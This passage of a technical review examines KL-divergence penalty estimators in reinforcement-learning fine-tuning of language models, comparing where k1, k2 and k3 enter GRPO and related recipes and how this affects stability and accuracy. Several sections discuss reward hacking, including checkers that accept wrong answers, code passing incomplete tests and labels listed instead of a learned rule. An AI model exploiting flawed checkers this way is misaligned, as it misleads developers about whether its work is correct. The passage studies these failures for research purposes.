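| k3 | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

k1 in the loss has no effect on average. The reference's log-probability doesn't depend on the logit, so differentiation removes it and leaves only the gradient of log π. This averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The term adds noise to training but no pull towards the reference.

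Differentiating k2 gives the log-ratio times the gradient of log π, the same term that k1 contributes to the gradient when used in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that using k2 in the loss is equivalent to using k1 in the reward when the samples come from the current policy. Of the three estimators, only k2 therefore has the correct gradient in the loss, although it is also the only one that is biased as an estimate of the KL.

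k3 in the reward pushes in the wrong direction. k1 is positive for the first token, which the policy overuses, and negative for the second. Subtracting it from the reward discourages the first token and encourages the second. k3 is positive for both and much larger for the second, so subtracting it mainly penalizes the token that the policy already produces too rarely. As that token becomes rarer, its penalty grows.

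Using k3 in the loss, as GRPO does, gives 0.300, which is the gradient of the forward KL. Using it in both the reward and the loss would give 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222, the correct gradient.

### The objective behind k3 in the loss

In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) argue that k3 restrains the policy only by accident. Multiplying its extra term, δ − 1, by any number m leaves the average of the estimate equal to the KL divergence, but makes the gradient of the loss m times the forward-KL gradient. At m = 0 the estimator is k1, and the penalty no longer restrains the policy.

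The forward KL also has a different optimum. For a single choice, such as one token, the policy that maximizes E_π[r] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π) is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If answers A, B and C were single tokens, this policy at β = 1 would give them 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 under the tilted distribution. The difference is small here, but it is large for the nonsense answer D with its mistaken reward of 10. The tilted distribution produces D 0.8 per cent of the time, whereas the forward-KL optimum produces it 89 per cent of the time.

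In simulations with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos confirmed that the policy converges to this other optimum when k3 is in the loss. When they minimized the penalty alone, with k1 in the loss, the divergence grew because the noise made the policy drift.

Tang and Munos's language-model experiments suggest that the error matters little while the policy stays near the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on MATH competition problems with β = 0.001. Using k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each KL divergence as the correct gradient, while using k1 in the loss required a larger divergence for the same reward. They suspect that the two directions of KL are almost interchangeable this close to the reference. In the two-token example, a policy of 0.55 and 0.45 has a true gradient of 0.0497 and a forward-KL gradient of 0.0500. At 0.99 and 0.01, the gradients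 are 0.045 and 0.490, and 99 per cent of the larger one comes from the token that the policy samples 1 per cent of the time.

To test a case with a large divergence, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter model by minimizing only the KL between them. Using the correct gradient for each token steadily reduced the reverse KL, while using k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

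### Effects on later tokens

Each token in a response affects the KL of the tokens after it. The gradient of the whole response's KL accounts for this effect, but a separate loss on each token does not. Suppose a response can open in two ways. After one opening the policy continues exactly as the reference would, and after the other its remaining tokens have a KL of 5 nats. The gradient of the whole response's KL discourages the second opening, while the per-token loss only pushes the later tokens toward the reference.

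PPO-based RLHF accounts for each token's effect on later KL penalties, because the return at each token includes those penalties. GRPO's loss term does not, even when every sample comes from the current policy. In the distillation experiment, the gradient for the whole sequence reduced the KL faster than any loss applied token by token, and reducing its variance made it faster still.

Simply moving the KL term into GRPO's reward creates a different problem, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* analyzes. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every response in a group is correct, the penalized rewards differ only in the KL term, so the division cancels β. A β of 0.0001 then has almost the same effect as a β of 0.1.

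This happens because dividing by the standard deviation changes what GRPO maximizes. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the normalized advantage follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. A penalty inside the reward goes through the same transformation, so it no longer acts as a separate term. The paper proposes computing the advantage from the checker's reward alone, then subtracting β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end. The claim that k1 belongs in the reward therefore holds for algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation.

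### Training runs with each combination

Liu and colleagues compared k1, k2 and k3 as loss terms in GRPO, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,300 mathematics prompts with β set to 0.5 and one gradient step per batch. Training with k1 was nearly indistinguishable from training without a penalty. Both k2 and k3 limited the policy's drift from the reference, but k2 kept the policy closer and made rewards and response lengths less variable.

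Shah and colleagues ran the broadest test, trying both k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They first compared the gradient estimates with the known exact gradient of a toy model of binary sequences. Only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased estimate, and k3 in the reward had the largest bias.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each prompt, they sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens. They computed each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other four from its own reward. They did not divide by a standard deviation, which avoided the problem with GRPO's normalization.

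k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse in both models at every β. k1 in the loss was erratic. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, while the paper's text and figure caption disagree about 0.1. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as training without a penalty, as the theory predicts. Shah and colleagues blame the instability on the added noise. Llama's instability did not follow the size of β, so chance may also have played a part.

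Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss trained stably, and both did better with a smaller β. Shah and colleagues tested these models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaging over 32 answers per question and three random seeds. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss by a relative 6.21 per cent on mathematics and 19.06 per cent on the science questions. For Llama, the relative gain was larger on mathematics (15.94 per cent) than on science (3.65 per cent).

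The cause of the advantage is less clear. The two versions can restrain the policy by different amounts at the same β, and both did better with a weaker penalty, so part of the gap may reflect the strength of the restraint. Another experiment makes the gradient a more likely explanation. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with the estimate in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct for both k1 and k3. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone. k3 in both places did best on the science questions, and k1 in the reward alone did best on mathematics.

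Shah and colleagues also checked whether the policies' behavior explained the difference in accuracy. Using k3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, as expected, and using k1 in the reward gave lower entropy, meaning less random token choices. They say that neither measurement directly explains the difference. Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with k2 in the loss than with k3, even though k2 in the loss should match k1 in the reward. The effect on entropy therefore seems to depend on the model, the algorithm or the value of β.

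A KL penalty with a correct gradient can still fail to improve performance. Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on CodeIO, a task in which the model predicts a program's output from its input, or its input from its output, without running the code. At β = 0.1, the run without a penalty performed best, while putting k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward hurt performance.

### Asynchronous training

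Large training runs often generate responses on some machines while others update the policy. This keeps all the machines busy, but the responses come from an older version of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. They set β to 0.005, let the responses lag 5, 10 or 20 updates behind the current policy, and trained for up to 350 steps.

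Here, training was unstable without a KL penalty. It remained unstable with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward, but was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Runs with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a lag of 10 updates gave the same result, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every evaluation.

None of the four versions has an unbiased gradient for old samples. The results for k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss show that a penalty can stabilize training even if its gradient is only approximately right. They also limit what we can conclude from the CodeIO result, because a penalty that is unnecessary with fresh samples may be needed with old ones.

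### The missing importance weight

GRPO has a milder form of this problem whenever it takes several gradient steps on one batch. The tokens come from π_old, but the KL divergence is an average over tokens from π. Multiplying each token's term by the importance weight π/π_old corrects for this difference. GRPO applies the weight to the reward term but not to the KL term.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identified the omission of the importance weight. Suppose the samples in the two-token example come from an older policy with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Without the weight, k3 averages 0.290 instead of 0.193, and its gradient in the loss is 0.525 instead of 0.222. Part of the gradient error comes from differentiating k3, which gives 0.300 even with fresh samples, and the missing weight adds the rest.

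DeepSeek, the company that introduced GRPO, later corrected the term in its own training. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), multiplies k3 by the weight:

KL_t ≈ [π(y_t | h_t) / π_old(y_t | h_t)] × (δ − 1 − log δ)

This weight also corrects the direction of the KL if the trainer differentiates the weight along with k3. Differentiating the weight gives k3 and differentiating k3 gives 1 − δ, each multiplied by the weight and the gradient of log π. These two coefficients sum to −log δ, the coefficient in the true gradient. In the example, the result is again 0.222, whereas treating the weight as a constant would give 0.300.

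*DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes unstable training to tokens that have become much less likely under the policy than under the reference. Suppose a token has probability 0.5 under the reference, 0.01 under the policy that sampled it and 0.001 under the current policy. Without the correction, k3 in the loss multiplies the gradient of log π by 1 − 500 = −499, which pushes the token's probability up sharply. With the correction, the multiplier is 0.1 × (−6.2) = −0.62. As the token's current probability falls towards zero, the uncorrected multiplier grows without limit, while the corrected one shrinks to zero. According to the report, the noisy updates accumulate and degrade the model's later samples.

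This explanation fits the mathematics, but DeepSeek introduced the correction along with three other stabilizing changes, so the stability of the whole recipe does not show how much the correction contributed. As another way to avoid extreme updates, Liu and colleagues suggest a penalty whose multiplier always stays between −1 and 1.

The corrected estimator still works token by token, so it leaves out each token's effect on later ones and does not correct for the older policy having generated the preceding text. A complete correction would multiply the weights of all tokens in the response. If each weight were 1.01, their product over 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000, and a single response could dominate the batch. Shah and colleagues identify the resulting variance as the obstacle to an unbiased gradient for long responses.

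Zhang and colleagues derived corrected losses for both directions of KL and tested them in their method, Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG). They treat the direction as a design choice, whereas Tang and Munos call the forward-KL gradient of k3 a bug. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the best reverse-KL version peaked at 52.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.4 for DAPO and 40.6 for GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, a forward-KL version did best.

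These gains do not isolate the effect of the missing weight, because Zhang and colleagues made other changes too. They penalized divergence from a regularly updated copy of the policy instead of a fixed reference, gave RPG a wider clip range than the GRPO baseline, and adopted DAPO's method of filtering out prompts that are too easy or too hard.

### Comparing a penalty with β = 0

Identifying the objective a training run optimized requires knowing the KL estimator and where it was applied, as well as the value of β. If the program had k1 in the loss, a comparison with β = 0 compares two runs without a penalty, one of which has extra noise. Neither equal results nor a worse result with the supposed penalty would then be evidence about whether a KL penalty helps or harms training. Likewise, a collapse with k3 in the reward is not evidence against KL penalties, because on average that term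 pushes the policy away from the reference.

Comparisons that use k3 in the loss are more informative, since the term does restrain the policy. But the penalty they test is closer to forward KL, and it often omits the importance weight. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 used this version. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for unusually long training, put k2 in the loss, which gives the right gradient for each token as long as the samples come from the current policy. If DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL lead to different conclusions about the penalty, the implementation could be part of the reason.

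Tang and Munos say that the code of two widely used open-source projects, TRL and Open Instruct, may be affected. VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL all support k1 in the reward, and Shah and colleagues list the settings that select it in each. To interpret a published comparison, a reader therefore needs to know the estimator, where it is applied, the number of gradient steps per batch and how the algorithm normalizes rewards.

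The error matters least in short runs that stay near the reference, where the correct gradient and k3 in the loss behave almost identically. It can matter a great deal in long reasoning runs, where the policy has time to move far from the reference. But faulty gradients cannot fully explain why developers weaken the penalty. When Shah and colleagues trained on fresh samples, even k1 in the reward gave better results at a smaller β.

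## Why reasoning recipes weaken or drop the penalty

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, kept a KL penalty. DeepSeek researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 math questions with β = 0.04. For each question, they sampled 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens and scored them with a learned reward model. They took only one gradient step per batch, so the clip had no effect and the KL penalty was the main explicit restraint. They put the penalty in the loss instead of the reward to keep the advantage calculation simple.

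Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, also kept the KL penalty, but they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded answers that passed rule-based checks for correctness. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and responses grew much longer. Because a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of training steps, they periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy.

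Two other recipes from 2025 removed the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, trained Qwen2.5-32B with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. *DAPO* argues that RLHF should change a model's behavior without moving it far from the initial model, but that a model learning long reasoning can move much further, so the restriction is unnecessary. The need for large changes explains why a penalty might hinder training, but it doesn't show that the penalty has no benefit. The trained model scored 50 points on the 2024 AIME, compared with 30 for ordinary GRPO. *DAPO* attributes this gain to five other changes and does not measure the effect of removing the penalty.

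Open-Reasoner-Zero also started from a pretrained model, but used PPO and rewarded only correctness. Its developers removed the penalty from both the reward and the loss, and reported that this gave the best stability and final performance. *Recent reasoning research*, a review in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, supports dropping the penalty for pretrained models, which have to change more to become reasoning models, but notes that it could still help when training starts from a model that already follows instructions.

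The case for removing the penalty rests on four claims: rewards based on checked answers are hard to exploit, long reasoning requires a large departure from the starting model, running the reference model takes a lot of compute, and other limits already keep training stable. These claims are largely independent, so some may hold for a given recipe while others don't.

### Correct answers and accepted errors

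A program that checks a final answer against the known solution gives no credit for long sentences or cheerful words, so it is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Its rewards are also bounded, which avoids the failure that Kwa and colleagues described for heavy-tailed reward errors.

Developers still have to choose questions that a program can check reliably. *DAPO* rewrote its problems so that every answer was an integer, which reduced parsing errors. According to Interconnects, the training questions for Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model from 2025, excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Open-Reasoner-Zero also left out multiple-choice and proof problems. The claim that checked answers leave a model little to exploit is therefore strongest for carefully selected mathematics problems.

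In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study checkers that accept some wrong responses. They call these accepted responses hacks. For example, code can pass every available test but fail on inputs the tests omit. In another example they cite, a model should infer a general rule from labeled examples but instead lists each example's label, and the checker accepts the list. They assume the checker never rejects a correct response.

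The tilted distribution shows how a KL penalty affects these mistakes. Suppose the reference gives a correct response 20 per cent of the time, an accepted error 5 per cent of the time and a rejected response otherwise. Both kinds of accepted response earn a reward of 1, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives correct responses 80 per cent of the time and accepted errors 20 per cent of the time. At β = 1, the figures are 38 and 9.5 per cent, so the stronger penalty roughly halves the rates of both errors and correct responses.

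In both cases, one in five accepted responses is an error, as under the reference, because the penalty depends on how probable a response was under the reference, not on whether it is correct. If the reference had instead been correct 5 per cent of the time and produced accepted errors 20 per cent of the time, the policy at β = 0.1 would be wrong 80 per cent of the time.

Without a penalty, every mixture of correct responses and accepted errors earns the full reward, and the course of training determines which mixture the policy reaches. Moya and colleagues model this as gradient ascent with infinitely small steps. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are errors, and let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The share q grows if

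(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when an update that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with q because common errors contribute more to the reward gradient. If each kind of response had its own parameter, the first term would be −1 and the second 2q, so errors would gain share only if they already made up more than half of accepted responses. In the example with one error in five, training without a penalty would then reduce the share of errors, while the KL-regularized optimum would preserve it. In a real network the three kinds of response share parameters, so errors can gain share from a much lower starting point.

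Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot reveal the problem. Two worlds can differ in which accepted responses are wrong and still produce identical prompts, samples, rewards and gradients. So no method that relies only on this record, including regularization, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing correct responses. They propose auditing some accepted responses for correctness and using the results to correct the updates. In their language-model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed this trend.

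The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a penalty can still help if the reference almost never produces a particular exploit and β is large enough. If an exploit appears once in a million reference responses, a policy that produces it every time incurs a KL penalty of 13.8β. To cancel a reward of 1, β would have to be above 0.07, which is more than the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. A smaller β may slow the discovery of such an exploit, but it leaves a strong incentive to use it.

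### The distance that reasoning requires

If the reference already solves a problem some of the time, a policy can become perfectly accurate without moving far from it. Suppose the reference succeeds 15.6 per cent of the time. A policy that produces only the correct responses, in their original proportions, has a KL of −ln 0.156, or 1.9 nats. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.07, while the reward rises by 0.84. Even if the reference succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the KL is 6.9 nats and the penalty is 0.28. These figures don't depend on the length of the responses.

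Training does not usually find the policy with the smallest KL, though. It can change the style of every response, and those changes add up. An average log-ratio of 0.01 per token over 10,000 tokens gives a penalty of 4 at β = 0.04, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. Some useful reasoning may also be extremely rare under the reference. If a successful kind of self-checking had a reference probability of e^(−100), a policy that always used it would need β below 0.01 for the gain in reward to exceed the penalty. The objection to the penalty is therefore much stronger if training has to create new ways of reasoning than if it only selects among those the model already has.

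The supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper argues that putting the KL penalty in the reward, as PPO-based RLHF does, may implicitly penalize length and keep responses from getting longer. *EMA Policy Gradient* recommends GRPO's token-by-token penalty for reasoning, because a penalty on the whole response does not help when the reasoning is long and the reward is reliable.

Experiments by Shah and colleagues favored the opposite choice, putting the log-ratio in the reward, but their responses had at most 1,024 tokens, so the penalty accumulated over far fewer tokens. A whole-response penalty is closer to the stated objective, but with long responses it may need a much smaller β for the reward to have any influence.

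The starting model also affects what the penalty preserves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's initial reference was a pretrained model that had not learned to act as an assistant. During training, R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning. The supplement suggests that this may have come from the pretraining data, which were mostly in those two languages. If so, penalizing divergence from the pretrained model could do little to prevent it. DeepSeek instead addressed the mixing directly with a reward for consistent language.

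### The cost of the reference model

PPO-based RLHF can require four large models: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value function. GRPO removes the value function, and a program can replace the reward model. That leaves only the policy and the reference, so removing the reference simplifies training much more than it would in RLHF.

DeepSeek's policy and reference each had 671 billion parameters, or about 1.3 terabytes per model at two bytes per parameter. According to the supplement, the training software generated responses first, then loaded the reference and any reward model, ran each over the finished text, and moved them to system memory or disk to make room for training. The reference processes a response's tokens in parallel, so its pass should take less time than generating them one at a time.

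The saving is therefore a practical reason to drop a penalty that brings no benefit, but it is not evidence that the penalty brings none. The saving is also smaller when training includes tasks without a checkable answer, because the software then has to run a reward model over the responses anyway.

### Stability from other limits

DAPO had no KL penalty and relied on the clip to limit each update. It loosened the clip by raising the upper bound on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, but kept the lower bound at 0.8.

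The researchers raised the bound because the sampled responses had become nearly identical early in training. Under the ordinary clip, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to almost 1, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further. The higher bound lets it reach 0.0128. If its probability rose by the maximum in every batch, the token would reach one half in 16 batches, compared with 22 under the ordinary clip.

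The clip still does not bound the total distance, and with the wider range, answer C could go from 0.2 to 1 in seven rounds instead of nine. How far a policy drifts depends on the rewards and the learning rate. Lambert shows a public run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with β = 0, in which the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated while reward kept rising over about a million responses. This run shows that a policy can drift without collapsing, but a single run cannot rule out collapse in others.

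DAPO also has more specific protections. Ordinary GRPO first averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. The DAPO paper reports that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, which this averaging barely discouraged. DAPO instead gives every token in the batch equal weight and adds a penalty for responses that approach the maximum length. These changes do part of what the KL penalty did in RLHF, but only for faults that the developers have noticed.

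### Resetting and relaxing the reference

A developer who wants the policy to move further can keep the penalty and periodically reset the reference to a more recent version of the policy. *DeepSeekMath* included an iterative version of GRPO that set the reference to the current policy at the start of each iteration and retrained the reward model on the policy's new responses. DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, the recipe for unusually long training, also reset the reference during the run. According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL's resets overcame the loss of performance that had led others to remove the penalty, while the penalty still helped prevent overfitting and instability.

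If each stage reached its optimum, the effect of resets would be easy to calculate. The first stage multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β). The second starts from the result and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k stages with the same reward,

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

This is the tilted distribution for the original reference with β divided by k. In the three-answer example, one stage at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.529. Four stages give it 0.972, the same as a single stage at β = 0.25. Resets therefore limit how far the policy moves in each stage, but its total distance from the original reference can keep growing. Real stages usually stop before the optimum, so the outcome also depends on how long each stage lasts.

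A reset also makes the penalty preserve the policy's behavior at that point. If the policy has learned to exploit the checker, the new reference includes the exploit, and the penalty discourages unlearning it. The penalty also no longer favors the return of an answer that the policy has almost stopped producing. A developer therefore has to check the model for both problems before a reset.

Gradually lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference model without changing the reference. At the end of a schedule from 1 to 0.25, the ideal policy for the three-answer example is the same as after four completed stages at β = 1. But the penalty still measures distance from the original model, so it continues to push up the probability of an answer that has become rare.

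Instead of occasional resets, *EMA Policy Gradient* moves the reference a little after every update. Its parameters θ_ref follow an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters θ:

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

If η is 0.99 and the policy moves at a steady pace, the reference trails it by roughly the distance the policy covers in 100 updates. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it ends up from the original model. Deep Q-learning, an older family of reinforcement-learning methods, uses the same kind of slowly changing copy to provide stable targets. Two methods from 2024, TR-DPO and WARP, had already used one as the reference in preference training.

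The penalty can itself make training unstable if its corrections are too large. With α for the learning rate and λ for the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters, the paper derives the condition

αβλ < 1 + η

If αβλ is below η, the distance between policy and reference settles smoothly. If αβλ is between η and 1 + η, the distance oscillates as it settles. Above 1 + η, each correction overshoots by more than the last. The derivation assumes that the gradient and the Fisher matrix change very slowly. In tests with a search engine, starting from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the full method improved on GRPO by an average of 35.6 per cent across seven question-answering datasets. The method also used a new KL estimator, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement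 came from the moving reference.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, keep the reference model fixed but weaken the penalty at tokens where that model is uncertain. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers by writing out every step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers. The model's errors clustered at a few critical tokens, where it tended to treat a number as if it had fewer digits. A mistake there almost always made the final answer wrong.

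They multiply the log-ratio at each token by a weight

w = [ (H_max − H) / H_max ]^κ

where H is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and κ controls how sharply the penalty falls as uncertainty rises. Suppose the vocabulary has 20 characters and the reference is evenly split between two of them. With κ = 10, the weight is 0.07. Where the reference is certain of one character, the weight is 1 and the full penalty applies.

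This version clearly beat the ordinary penalty on eight-digit addition after initial training on numbers of up to seven digits. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its original level. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that where the reference is confidently wrong, rather than uncertain, the full penalty still discourages the model from correcting the mistake. They tested only this one small model and task, so it is unclear whether critical tokens are as easy to identify in ordinary reasoning.

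### Recipes in 2026

By 2026, several prominent recipes had no KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. TMax, a recipe Lambert helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal, also uses β = 0, chosen after tests of a small penalty. The Open Instruct training code, by contrast, includes the penalty in its loss, with β fixed at 0.05.

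*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from KL penalties of different strengths. DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning, tool use and general assistance in a single reinforcement-learning stage, and found that a weak penalty or none could improve performance in mathematics and some other domains. The report does not explain why domains differ, but the rewards may be one reason. Rules scored the reasoning and tool-use tasks, while a generative reward model scored the general tasks by judging each response against a set of criteria for its prompt. A policy has more opportunity to exploit a reward model of this kind than to exploit rules.

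These examples come from developers who publish their methods, so they may not be representative of the industry. *DAPO* (2025), for example, states that OpenAI concealed key details of o1's training when it announced the model.

### Drift from the sampling policy

An agent that uses tools may take more than 20 turns, each with its own reasoning and commands, to complete a task. In asynchronous training, the policy may change while such a task is in progress, so one response can contain text from several versions of the policy. Lambert argues that drift from the sampling policy has therefore become the main cause of failure in these runs, ahead of drift from the initial model. In TMax, instability increased with more than ten turns and was absent with fewer than five.

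Software differences also cause drift. Developers generate text with programs optimized for speed and update the model with different ones, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. The policy that generated the data can therefore differ slightly from the policy as the training program computes it, even before the first update.

A KL penalty against the reference does not measure this mismatch. Suppose the generating software gave a sampled token a probability of 0.02, while the trainer and the reference both give it 0.002. The log-ratio between policy and reference is zero, so the token adds nothing to the penalty, even though the ratio between the current and sampling policies is 0.1. The penalty can still help indirectly by making the policy change more slowly, which may be why it stabilized the asynchronous runs of Shah and colleagues.

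PPO's clip does compare the new policy with the sampling policy, but it uses the probability ratio for one token, which is a poor measure of how much the distribution has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003, the ratio is 3, far outside the usual clipping range, although only 0.0002 of probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is inside the range, although 0.15 has moved.

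Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the ratio with a direct estimate of the divergence between the two policies. It treats each choice as having two outcomes, the sampled token or any other, and calculates the total variation distance between the policies, which is then the absolute difference in the sampled token's probability. For the two tokens above, the distances are 0.0002 and 0.15. DPPO masks tokens based on this distance, removing their gradients from the update. This lets the policy keep learning from rare tokens, whose ratios vary wildly, while restraining changes that move a lot of probability.

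Lambert describes GLM-5's method, IcePop, and Kimi's limit on the log-ratio as serving the same purpose, because they also mask gradients instead of clipping them. The difference matters most for tokens with negative advantages. Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.001, the trainer gives it 0.1, and its advantage is −1. The ratio is 100. PPO takes the smaller of the unclipped term, −100, and the clipped term, −1.2, so the token has 100 times its normal weight. A mask that excludes such a ratio removes the token from the update.

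*DeepSeek-V3.2* masks whole responses. For a response of T tokens, it calculates the average

d = (1/T) Σ_t log [π_old(y_t | h_t) / π(y_t | h_t)]

and ignores the reward term for that response if d exceeds a threshold and the advantage is negative. A large d means that the current policy has become much less likely to write the response than the sampling policy was. The report's explanation is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, whereas bad responses that it would no longer write can mislead the update. Responses with positive advantages always remain. DeepSeek takes π_old from the generating software, so d includes both the age of the response and the mismatch between programs.

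The average detects drift spread across a response better than it detects a single extreme token. A log-ratio of 7 at one token means a thousandfold change in probability, but it adds only 0.007 to the average over 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek reports that the mask improved stability in some otherwise unstable runs.

DeepSeek also removed two causes of the mismatch. One arises because its models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The generating and training programs can select different parts for the same text, so DeepSeek records the selection during generation and repeats it during training. DeepSeek describes this as crucial for stability.

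The other correction is for top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens during generation. If the remaining tokens have 90 per cent of the probability, the sampler divides their probabilities by 0.9. If the training code doesn't account for this, it calculates a log-ratio of 0.105 at every token, even when the policy has not changed. DeepSeek therefore excludes the same tokens when it calculates the current policy's probabilities. Using this correction with top-p sampling also kept the model from mixing languages.

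Like PPO's clip, all these methods compare the policy with a recent copy, so small changes can accumulate over many batches. DeepSeek's response mask applies only to the reward term, so a masked response still contributes to the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the reference.

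## Effects on training stability and accuracy

Developers who removed the KL penalty usually changed other parts of their training recipes too, so their final scores don't isolate the penalty's effect. Comparisons of runs that differ only in β are better evidence, but their results are mixed. Some measure training reward, some measure accuracy on separate tests, and some measure the policy's entropy. These measures can disagree, because a policy can earn more reward in training while its accuracy on separate tests falls.

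### Runs that did better without a penalty

Open-Reasoner-Zero provides the clearest case for removing the KL penalty. It did best without one, but under favorable conditions, with carefully selected mathematics questions and no tool use. Shah and colleagues' CodeIO runs on fresh samples also did best without a penalty, but the comparison was with β = 0.1, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a much smaller value.

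Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, tried a KL penalty on much longer tasks. They trained Qwen 3.5 9B to work in a computer terminal, with up to 64 tool calls per task, and their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered overall reward. They report this in a single sentence and don't give β or the size of either effect.

They instead stabilized training by computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduced the mismatch between the generating and training software, and by replacing GRPO with DPPO. They also sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 8. With these changes and β = 0, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of terminal tasks, rose from 16.1 to 28.8 per cent.

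Stability mattered less here because the final model was the checkpoint with the best score on a second benchmark, out of those evaluated every 100 steps. A collapse at step 400 therefore did little harm if the model at step 300 was good. A developer planning a much longer run might accept lower reward in exchange for milder collapses.

Lower training reward may not mean worse answers, either. For a later version of their paper, Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review their original 14,601 tasks. It flagged 76.4 per cent for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9 per cent for giving away the answer. They had tried the KL penalty before repairing these tasks, so part of the extra reward in the runs without it could have come from incorrect solutions that passed the tests.

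### Runs that deteriorated without a penalty

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that operate websites and phone apps by looking at screenshots and choosing actions such as a click or a swipe. The reward depended almost entirely on whether the agent's action matched the one a demonstrator took on the same screen. A matching action was reliably good, but other actions often would have worked too, so a mismatch didn't reliably indicate a bad action.

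Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with GRPO, comparing a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0 with 0.001 for the 3-billion-parameter model and with 0.005 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training rewards were almost the same with and without the penalty, but without it, entropy fell sharply and performance on separate tests declined as training went on. They call this a form of reward hacking. It also looks like ordinary overfitting, because one of the tests that declined scores actions in much the same way as the training reward.

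They also tried larger values of β on the 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of single actions the agent got right on three tests and the percentage of whole tasks it finished in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone environment.

| β | Web actions | Phone actions, given only the overall goal | Phone actions, given an instruction for the step | Complete phone tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
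| 0 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 87.2 | 21.7 |
| 0.001 | 42.7 | 55.8 | 89.5 | 25.2 |
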